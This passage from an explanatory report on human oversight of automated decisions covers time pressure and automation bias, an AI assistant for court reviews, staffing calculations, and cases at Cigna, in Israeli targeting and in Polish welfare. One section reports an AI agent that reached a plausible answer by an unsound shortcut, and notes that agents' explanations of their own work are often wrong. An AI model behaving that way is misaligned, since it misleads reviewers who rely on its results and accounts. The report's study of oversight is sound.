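When the advice was on screen from the start, the timer increased over-reliance by 18 percentage points but reduced accuracy by only 0.03. The AI was right often enough that people who had stopped checking it made few extra mistakes. An agency that made the same change and tracked only overall accuracy might barely notice the rise in over-reliance, so the trial has to count seeded errors separately.

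The first experiment, with 159 people, did not find the effect. Over-reliance on advice shown with the question rose from 51% to 56%, a difference that could easily be chance. Each person switched between timed and untimed blocks, and the habit of hurrying seems to have carried over between them. That explanation is plausible and was the reason for running the second experiment, but the main result still rests on one study of a puzzle game with nothing at stake.

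Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have studied the same question with luggage X-rays. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image, with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. When the advice came before people had looked at the image, the shorter time made their decisions worse with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time hurt only those without an aid. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), a later study of the same task, found that hurried people were more likely to miss dangerous items even with automated help.

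Time pressure can also help. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it. Under pressure, they followed the aid and matched or beat it. This is compatible with the findings of Swaroop and colleagues, since hurried people relied more on the machine in both cases. Whether that helps depends on how often the machine is right. But agencies employ reviewers for the cases where the machine is wrong, so the result is little reassurance to them.

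There is less evidence from professionals. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports the pathology experiment mentioned earlier, which found a 7% rate of automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

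Bad advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one 19 times out of 280 under each condition, with and without the countdown. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but the difference is only suggestive because there were so few cases. The evidence that people moved closer to the AI's figure when hurried is stronger because it draws on all the estimates.

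*Stuck on Suggestions* reanalysed the same experiment and found that the AI's number had nearly as much influence on people's final estimates as their own earlier judgement, and more under the countdown. Experienced staff relied on the AI's number less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

Some of the conflict comes from what the researchers counted. Swaroop and colleagues included every bad recommendation that a person followed, even if that person would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases where someone had been right before the AI changed their mind. The kind of deadline matters too. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real pathologists are under pressure from the volume of specimens, not a countdown on each one. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw the AI's advice, and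 then had time to reconsider. Cutting that time usually made people rely on the AI less, presumably because they kept their first answers.

The most useful finding for the agency may be that, in both the puzzle and the luggage experiments, time pressure did less harm when people made up their own minds before seeing the advice. In the timed puzzles, working in this order took 55 seconds instead of 41. If the agency wants its reviewers to reach a provisional view before the recommendation appears, it would need to run the trial that way, and six minutes may no longer be enough.

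### Four minutes for a default judgment

Reviewers can have far less time than their work requires, as at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When someone sues over a debt and the debtor never responds, the court can rule for the creditor without a hearing, which is called a default judgment. Because nobody argues the other side, court staff have to check the paperwork themselves. The court sends them as many as 30,000 of these debt requests a year.

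Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. They calculated this figure from the weekly number of requests and the attorney-hours assigned to them, not by timing reviews, so it measures the time available per case. In those four minutes, an attorney has to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

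For their own audit, the researchers had law students apply detailed guidelines to 188 cases in which the court had already granted judgment. The students took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. This is the closest measure here of the time required, though experienced attorneys would probably be quicker. In the audit, 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds that the researchers checked, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

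The researchers see the caseload, and the four minutes it allowed, as a cause, but the audit can't prove it. The court also lacked a standard checklist, and more time might have changed little without a list of things to look for.

The researchers then built an AI assistant to test whether it could help. It reads the file, recommends whether to mark each of seven requirements as satisfied, and links each recommendation to the passage or table it relies on. Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. They had up to 10 minutes a case, a limit based on the averages in a pilot. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

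| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per requirement | 88% | 94% |
| Average time per requirement | About 49 seconds | About 37 seconds |
| Rejected cases with a defect that should block judgment (11 reviews) | 73% | 82% |
| Spotted a creditor asking for more than its complaint allowed (18 reviews) | 61% | 94% |
| Spotted a problem with the debtor's address (19 reviews) | 68% | 63% |

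The gains in accuracy and speed are statistically solid. The speed gain cuts a review of seven requirements from just under six minutes to a little over four, close to the time the court's attorneys have. The figures for catching defects are much less reliable, since a difference of one case moves them by five to nine points. Setting a detection target would require far more faulty cases.

Accuracy also rose partly because students with the assistant raised fewer false alarms. When students working alone decided that a creditor hadn't properly proved the balance of the debt, they were right 30% of the time, compared with 57% for students with the assistant. Students sometimes followed wrong recommendations on points that others had judged correctly without help, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

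The tool saved time without making people careless, probably in large part because it linked to the evidence. The biggest savings, around 30%, mostly came on requirements where a reviewer would otherwise search many pages for a date or a balance, and confirming an answer is much quicker than finding it. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. At the agency, a screen that opened the right payslip at the right line might save a good part of the two minutes spent on the evidence check.

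The study doesn't show what would happen at four minutes, because everyone had the same ten-minute limit. It also lasted a single session, and the researchers acknowledge that over-reliance could develop over weeks or months. They are planning a year-long study with the court.

### Why an agent's work takes longer to check

So far the reviewer has had one output to check against a file. An AI agent that is given a goal makes a plan and carries it out, running code, searching, and changing files along the way. Its final answer may be short, but a reviewer who checks only that answer can miss how the agent reached it.

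Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe how this happened in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used recordings of fruit flies exposed to a small light that turned on and off. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first counted it as a success. When they checked its steps, they found that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another batch of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

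This agent and the reviewer would both have passed a seeded-error trial that scored only final answers. So the list of checks has to include the method, and each of those checks takes additional time.

Some of those checks require expertise as well as time. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The researchers explain that Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks reasonable, so a reviewer who doesn't know about this difference could study the graph for an hour without finding the error.

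The records that agents leave don't make review much quicker. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from east to west. To produce the answer, a pair of city names, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read the messages before checking anything. Passi and Singh don't consider asking the agent to explain itself a substitute, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

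A reviewer who watches the agent work can catch a mistake before it spreads, but has to understand a changing plan at the agent's speed. Careful instructions beforehand can prevent some mistakes, but they also take time to write. An estimate of the time needed has to cover whichever of these methods the organisation uses. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations that mandate oversight to provide dedicated time, training and staffing for it, instead of adding it to a full workload.

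A quick first check can shorten the work. The laboratory's lead researcher began checking the leg-movement task by looking at a simple plot of a fly's left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase when it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong and there is no point in reading further. This check takes a few seconds, but only because a specialist had worked out in advance which plot would reveal the problem. It also misses some errors, such as the one-frame shift, which leaves the plot looking normal.

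If the agency replaced its AI with an agent that searched public registers, wrote to employers and calculated the award, the six-minute figure would no longer apply. Reviewers would need to know which registers the agent had searched, whether it had found the right person, and what it had done when an employer didn't reply. The agency would have to draw up a new list and time it again, with seeded errors in the agent's steps as well as in its final recommendation.

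## Approvals made with too little time in insurance, warfare and welfare

Reporters and researchers have described three systems in which people formally approved a computer's output but rarely examined it. Doctors at an American insurer spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused. Israeli intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds on some bombing targets. Polish employment clerks changed the computer's decision in about 1 in 170 cases.

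Figures like these don't prove that the checking was poor. Reviewers may be quick because the cases are easy, or may accept nearly everything because the system is nearly always right. But they may also be under pressure, lack the authority to disagree, or never see the information they need. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator has to know what the reviewers could see and do, and ideally someone also re-examines a sample of the cases they approved.

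### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") for some routine tests. When a bill arrives, software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of conditions for which Cigna considers the test medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically, and if not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The patient has already had the test, so the decision is about who pays for it.

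In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. One medical director had refused 121,000 claims in two months, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000.

ProPublica later reported that the average of 1.2 seconds per claim came from internal Cigna spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. One spreadsheet listed the medical directors by name, with the number of cases each had handled in a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that every case counted in that column was a refusal.

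Some reviews may have taken much longer than the average of 1.2 seconds, but very few could have been careful. At that average, 300,000 claims take 100 hours in total. If the doctors had spent all of that time on five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed only 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of them. The next table shows how many doctors would have been needed for longer reviews, assuming that each had 300 hours for casework over the two months.

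| Time per claim | Total hours for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | One-third of a post |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 17 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 83 |

The doctors reached this speed by signing refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them told the reporters. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and two former Cigna doctors added that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team designed the process, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these refusals. If these accounts are right, the doctors had the formal power to approve a claim but lacked the information they needed to judge it.

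The short review time also made the scheme profitable. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it. It had therefore been cheaper for Cigna to pay small bills without question. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That comes to roughly $135 per refusal, less than an ordinary review would have cost. Cigna added the test. Muney said that having doctors check each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more of them, which he considered inefficient.

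### What happened to patients, and Cigna's answer

The refusals left some patients with bills of a few hundred dollars. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the record and found the test medically necessary. Cigna eventually paid.

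In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Appeals are therefore a weak substitute for checking claims before refusing them, and a poor measure of how often the doctors were wrong.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a public reply, Cigna described PxDx as simple software that matches codes, with no algorithms or artificial intelligence. According to the company:

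- PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and 94% of the claims that go through it are paid automatically.
- Medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match.
- The patient's doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.
- Most patients pay nothing extra, because providers in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for a refused claim.

Cigna also said that automatic payment gave its medical directors more time for complex reviews, according to *How algorithms are being used to deny health insurance claims in bulk*, a PBS interview by Rogin, Young and Fuisz with Maya Miller, one of the ProPublica reporters. Miller answered that patients often sign a form accepting responsibility for the cost, so they can still receive the bill.

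Cigna raised four specific objections after publication, but none concerned the 1.2-second figure. When patients sued, Cigna (2025) formally denied the paragraph of their complaint that contained the figure. That paragraph also makes several other allegations, so the denial doesn't show which ones Cigna disputes, and it gives no alternative figure.

### The court case and where it stands

The patients brought a class action in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse coverage on that ground. Cigna argued that its process met the state's rule because doctors approved or denied the claims.

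Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to make the decision, even if "a medical director pushes the button". On the state law, he wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

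The court has assumed, but not found, that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, because at that stage a judge has to treat the patients' factual allegations as true. Drozd also dismissed part of the case for three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after. Cigna had produced evidence that their claims never went through PxDx, and the three patients had no evidence to the contrary.

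The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its employees under oath. The two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut and shares much of the same evidence.

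### Were the claims simply easy?

Cigna has a reasonable argument that its quick reviews were adequate. Comparing two codes takes no medical skill, and a doctor who repeated the software's comparison would add little. In its request to have the case dismissed, Cigna (2024) cited Muney's explanation that PxDx cheaply identified claims the company "had a right to deny". RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, written by a critic of insurers, accepts that Cigna refuses some claims it should pay, but argues that van Terheyden's case doesn't prove wrongdoing.

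But a mismatch between codes doesn't settle whether a particular patient needed a test. The answer may be in the patient's file, which the doctors didn't open. The 94% figure doesn't help Cigna much either, because it covers the claims the software paid, and the dispute is about the other 6%.

Pressure to work quickly may also have played a part. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica reported in 2024 that a monthly dashboard let more than 70 medical directors compare their output. Three former directors said the dashboard showed that Cigna valued speed. Cigna replied that it expects thorough and independent reviews, and that it doesn't allow doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation.

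The evidence best supports the explanation that the process gave the doctors nothing to review. Even without targets, a doctor could not have made a better medical judgment from the same list of mismatched codes. More time would have helped only if the doctors had also opened the files. Even then, Cigna's coverage rules would have produced some disputed refusals, since van Terheyden's first appeal failed although a doctor had looked at his records.

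The number of wrong refusals among the 300,000 is unknown. The House committee that questioned Cigna in 2023 noted that about 80% of appealed refusals in the company's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. But those were refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and people who appeal tend to have stronger cases. A better test would be a review of a random sample of PxDx refusals by independent doctors with access to the full files.

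### UnitedHealth's targets and the newer state laws

A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns alleged pressure on staff to follow software's predictions. The company's naviHealth subsidiary used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. The patients' complaint alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide for planning care and doesn't decide coverage.

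If the allegation is true, those employees could have had plenty of time for each patient and still been unable to act on what they found. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. The allegation is still being litigated, and Georgetown Law's health litigation tracker lists a scheduling order from 31 March 2026.

Several states have since passed laws that require a clinician to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI refuse care on grounds of medical necessity and leaves that decision to a licensed professional. A law Arizona passed in 2025 goes further by requiring a medical director to review each such refusal individually and to use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

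When Cigna was using PxDx in California, the state already required a qualified professional to make these refusals, and Cigna said in its defence that its doctors did make them. A rule that covers only who decides can therefore still let doctors sign refusals in batches. Arizona's law is harder to satisfy with batch signatures because it also covers how the doctor decides. Neither law sets a minimum review time.

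### Twenty seconds for a bombing target

The evidence on warfare comes from testimony rather than company spreadsheets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine, together with the Hebrew site Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system called Lavender, which gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that at its peak the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

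The officers said that early in the war the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. He felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. The officer could in principle stop an attack, but this check could reveal a mistake only if the target was a woman.

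According to the same officers, staff had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its wider use. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so this isn't an estimate of deaths. The officers said the errors included police and civil defence workers, whose communication patterns resembled those of militants, and people who had been given a militant's old phone. Checking only that a person was male would have missed most of these errors.

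The attacks also harmed people other than those the system misidentified. The officers said that the army often bombed suspected militants at home, and that in the first weeks it accepted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant. A reviewer who correctly confirmed a target's identity could still approve an attack that killed a family. Commanders had decided to accept those deaths, and a longer identity check would not have changed that decision.

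In a statement that the *Guardian* published, the Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions of international law and the army's own rules.

The two accounts conflict on what analysts had to do before an attack. The 20-second figure comes from officers' memories, no log has been published to confirm it, and other people may have worked on a target before or after that check. Still, several officers described the same arrangement, and some defended it, including one who said he trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier.

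The officers' testimony suggests that the checks took only 20 seconds because superiors constantly demanded more targets and commanders had decided that no fuller check was necessary. Easy cases can't explain the short checks, because it is hard to tell from phone and surveillance data whether someone belongs to an armed group. The system's accuracy explains them only for someone willing to accept one error in ten. If the army's account is correct, these conclusions about the cause have no basis.

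### Smaller targeting teams and fewer people to review harm

Later reporting suggests that AI has reduced the labour needed for targeting. In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of American AI models. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told its reporters that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike. With AI, he said, the military was approving hundreds a week. This is one expert's estimate, and it doesn't show how many people now work on each strike.

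An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the system had linked people to a spreadsheet labelled "finals", which appeared to count against them. The spreadsheet listed about a thousand school students taking exams. The officer caught the mistake by looking at the document, but worried that younger colleagues under pressure to find targets quickly might miss similar ones.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes a similar reduction in staff in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps used the Maven Smart System, software that brings together intelligence and helps select targets. With it, about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of some 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. The corps also set itself a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target.

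If 20 people shared those decisions equally, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. Real teams divide the work differently, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The comparison is also based on the number of people, not the number of mistakes. Much of the earlier work was copying information between systems, and cutting that doesn't weaken anyone's judgment. But if a commander uses the savings to raise the number of targets instead of lengthening each review, the reviewers are no better off.

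Reviewing harm afterwards also requires staff, because an officer who approves a strike in a minute usually won't find out, even weeks later, who was in the building. In March 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon was moving to close its main office for reducing civilian harm, along with the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had established by law. These bodies provided systemic oversight by helping commanders learn from strikes that had killed civilians.

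### Poland's unemployment categories

In 2014, when Poland introduced the profiling system described earlier, about 1.8 million people were registered as unemployed. A clerk at the local employment office interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions, on topics such as age, education and readiness to work. The computer then assigned the person to one of the three categories of support. People in the third category, about a third of the total, had access to very little support.

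Clerks used their power to change the category in 0.58% of cases, according to government figures in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. This figure doesn't show how long clerks spent considering each result.

Clerks said they left the category alone because they had little time to think about it and feared trouble with their supervisors. Some also believed that the computer was more objective than they were. The EDPS reported that local managers resisted changes, which supports the clerks' concern about supervisors.

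The government had defended profiling as a way to match help to people's needs and spend limited money efficiently. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that it was unconstitutional for a ministerial regulation, instead of an act of parliament, to define what data the system could use. The national audit office had also criticised the scheme, and the government abolished it in 2019. The ruling was about the legal basis for collecting the data, not whether the clerks' oversight was too weak.

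Accuracy probably doesn't explain why the clerks changed so few categories. The computer would have had to sort people correctly more than 99% of the time using 24 questions. There was no agreed correct category to compare the results with, but clerks who met the applicants would probably have disagreed more often if they had felt free to. The cases probably weren't easy either, since it is difficult to predict what help someone needs to find work. The reasons the clerks gave suggest that they lacked time and practical authority, and that trust in the computer also contributed.

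The 0.58% may understate clerks' influence. A clerk who expected the computer to assign an unhelpful category could record an answer differently during the interview. The result would then need no change, and the clerk's judgment would not appear in the figures.

If reviewers at the invented agency changed 0.58% of its 1,200 daily recommendations, they would change about seven. The earlier example assumed that the AI gets 60 a day wrong, so at least 53 errors would get through. The agency could work this out only because it had an independent estimate of the AI's errors. Without one, seven changes a day could mean that the AI was excellent or that the reviewers had stopped checking.

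## Working out how many people are needed

Cigna would have needed 83 full-time doctors to give each refused claim five minutes. An organisation can do this calculation before it puts a system into use if it knows the number of cases, the minutes each case takes, the hours a reviewer actually spends on cases and the usual rate of absence. The result holds for cases that can wait until the next day. More people are needed for the same amount of work when alerts must be answered within minutes, or when many machines may need help at once.

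### From cases to posts

The invented agency has 1,200 cases a day, and its trial showed that a proper check takes six minutes.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work arriving each day | 1,200 cases × 6 minutes | 120 hours |
| Time one reviewer spends on cases | 6 productive hours × 80% occupancy | 4.8 hours |
| Reviewers on duty | 120 ÷ 4.8 | 25 |
| Reviewers employed, at 15% absence | 25 ÷ 0.85 | 30 |

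Productive hours are the hours left in the day after breaks, meetings and training. Occupancy is the share of those hours that a reviewer spends handling cases, here 80%. The other 20% goes on questions to colleagues, slow software, short pauses and times when the queue is empty. Absence covers holidays and illness. Dividing 120 hours by an eight-hour day, without these adjustments, gives 15 people, half the number the agency needs.

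The earlier figure of three and a half minutes per case assumed that each of the ten reviewers spent seven hours a day on casework. With 4.8 hours each, they have only 2.4 minutes per case.

Small changes in the assumptions move the answer by several posts:

| Assumption changed | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Absence of 20% instead of 15% | 32 |
| Occupancy of 70% instead of 80% | 34 |
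| Seven minutes per case instead of six | 35 |
| 1,500 cases a day instead of 1,200 | 37 |

The calculation can also be run backwards to check whether an existing team is large enough. If the agency has 12 reviewers on duty, they can give 57.6 hours a day to cases, or 2.9 minutes per case. That is slightly less than the three minutes per case that reviewers had in the agency's trial, when they missed over two-fifths of the seeded errors. If 12 is the number on the payroll, only about ten are at work on an average day, and the time falls to 2.4 minutes. An inspector can do this calculation in a few minutes and then ask the agency which figures it disputes.

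A team sized for the average day will fall behind on busy days. Suppose 1,500 cases arrive on a Monday. If the 25 reviewers keep to six minutes per case and 80% occupancy, they finish 1,200 and leave 300 for Tuesday, when another 1,200 arrive. To catch up, they could work at 90% occupancy and check 1,350 cases a day, which would clear the backlog in two days. A team that already works at 95% has almost no room to do this, so either the backlog stays or the reviewers clear it by checking less carefully.

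The 30 posts cover only the people who review cases. Senior staff for difficult cases and anyone who does systemic oversight are additional.

### Why urgent alerts need spare capacity

Suppose the agency's AI also raises an alert when a payment seems about to go to the wrong bank account, and somebody has to check each alert before the money leaves. The agency gets 30 alerts an hour and each takes four minutes to check, which adds up to two hours of work every hour. Two people would be enough only if the alerts arrived at perfectly regular intervals. In practice, five may come within a minute, followed by ten minutes with none, and staff can't use the quiet minutes to check alerts that haven't arrived yet.

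The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang studied the same problem in telephone exchanges early in the twentieth century. Call centres still use one of Erlang's formulas, Erlang C, to work out the chance that a new caller finds everyone busy and has to wait. Let A be the hours of work that arrive each hour, and N the number of people on duty. Then:

Chance of waiting = X ÷ (S + X)

X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

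S = 1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … , ending with Aᴺ⁻¹ ÷ (N − 1)!

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. For the agency, A is 2. With three people on duty, S is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and X is (8 ÷ 6) × 3 ÷ 1 = 4. The chance of waiting is therefore 4 ÷ 9, or 44%.

| People on duty | Occupancy | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait for those alerts | Alerts that wait over a minute |
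|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | The queue keeps growing | n/a | n/a |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 4 minutes | 35% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 2 minutes | 11% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 1 minute 20 seconds | 3% |

Cutting the team on duty from four people to three would raise the share of alerts that wait from 17% to 44%, even though the four spend only half their time handling alerts.

If the number of alerts doubles, every hour brings four hours of work. Four people would have to work without a pause, and because the alerts come unevenly, they could never clear the queue for good. With five people, 55% of alerts would have to wait, and with seven, 14% would. Twice the work therefore needs somewhat less than twice the staff for a similar service, because someone is more likely to be free in a larger team. For the same reason, one shared queue usually works better than several small ones, if everyone on the team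 can handle every kind of alert.

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently and at a steady average rate, so it fails when one event sets off many alerts. If a bank changed the format of its account numbers, for example, the agency's AI might flag all of that bank's customers in the same hour. The formula also assumes that the length of the queue doesn't affect how long reviewers spend on each alert. In practice, reviewers may hurry when the queue is long, and then waiting times look good even though the checks are worse.

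A desk that never closes needs many more employees than seats. If each of the agency's employees is scheduled on the alert desk for six hours a day, five days a week, and is absent 15% of the time, each covers an average of 25.5 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so one seat needs 6.6 employees and four seats need 27, rounded up.

Longer shifts reduce the number of people needed. Aurora, a driverless truck company, keeps staff ready at all hours to advise trucks that request help. They work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to a senator. That averages 42 hours a week, so staffing each seat at all hours takes four employees before any allowance for breaks and leave. May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, uses shorter shifts.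 Its letter to the same senator describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. An assistant on shift from 9:45 to 18:00 does 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Someone who supervises robots doesn't have a pile of cases to divide by minutes. The robots work by themselves for a while and then need attention. The number that one person can supervise at once is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave a simple formula for it:

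Fan-out = (time a machine runs unattended ÷ time per interaction) + 1

If a robot runs for ten minutes unattended and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can supervise six robots. While the supervisor spends two minutes on one robot, the other five keep working. Attending to those five takes ten minutes, and by then the first robot needs help again.

Olsen and Goodrich measured the unattended time by giving a robot a random starting point and goal, and timing how long it made acceptable progress. But people often stepped in sooner. A person may see that the robot is heading for a dead end before the robot detects a problem, or may not trust it. So the unattended time depends partly on the supervisor. Slowing the robot down also lengthens the unattended time, because the robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle. This raises the fan-out even though the robot gets less done.

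The formula assumes that the supervisor responds the moment a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding the time a machine spends waiting:

Fan-out = time unattended ÷ (time per interaction + waiting time) + 1

With one minute of waiting, the example becomes 10 ÷ 3 + 1, or 4.3, so the supervisor can handle four robots instead of six. A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed the problem. Noticing it can take seconds to minutes. People lose track when they have too much to do, but also when they have so little that they get bored.

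Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction in a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because people were slow to notice problems. Even when the drones were highly automated and the person only had to handle exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell describe the corrected number as an upper limit, so an organisation that receives a fan-out figure from a vendor should ask whether it includes waiting time, and then plan for fewer machines per person than the figure suggests.

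An organisation can also find its limit by testing. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, concludes that no single ratio of staff to driverless vehicles suits every company. It describes two ways to set one. A company can measure each person's workload and count how often it becomes too high, or it can add vehicles until failures appear and set the ratio near that point. The US aviation regulator uses a version of the second method for commercial drones. The company proposes a number of aircraft per pilot and has to show that it can operate safely at that number in the full range of conditions.

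The main advantage of testing to failure is that it requires no theory of attention. But a ratio close to the point of failure leaves little spare capacity, and the test covers only the conditions its designers thought to include. A company that tested its ratio only on ordinary days would learn very little about whether that ratio would work in a city-wide emergency.

### The evidence for a ceiling near 70%

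Several studies suggest that people start to do worse when they are busy more than about 70% of the time. Lee, Kolling and Lewis review the main ones in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*. In 1978 Schmidt modelled the work of air traffic controllers and found that delays grew rapidly as the share of time they were busy rose from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain reported in 2007 that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70%. In a 2010 experiment, Cummings and colleagues found the same threshold for people using planning software to control several drones.

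Part of this comes from how queues work rather than from the limits of the human mind. If one person handles alerts that take four minutes each, Erlang's formula gives an average wait of 4 minutes at 50% occupancy, 9 at 70%, 16 at 80% and 36 at 90%. Schmidt's study used a queueing model, so much of its result may come from this effect. The later studies measured people's performance, so they are better evidence that people themselves struggle.

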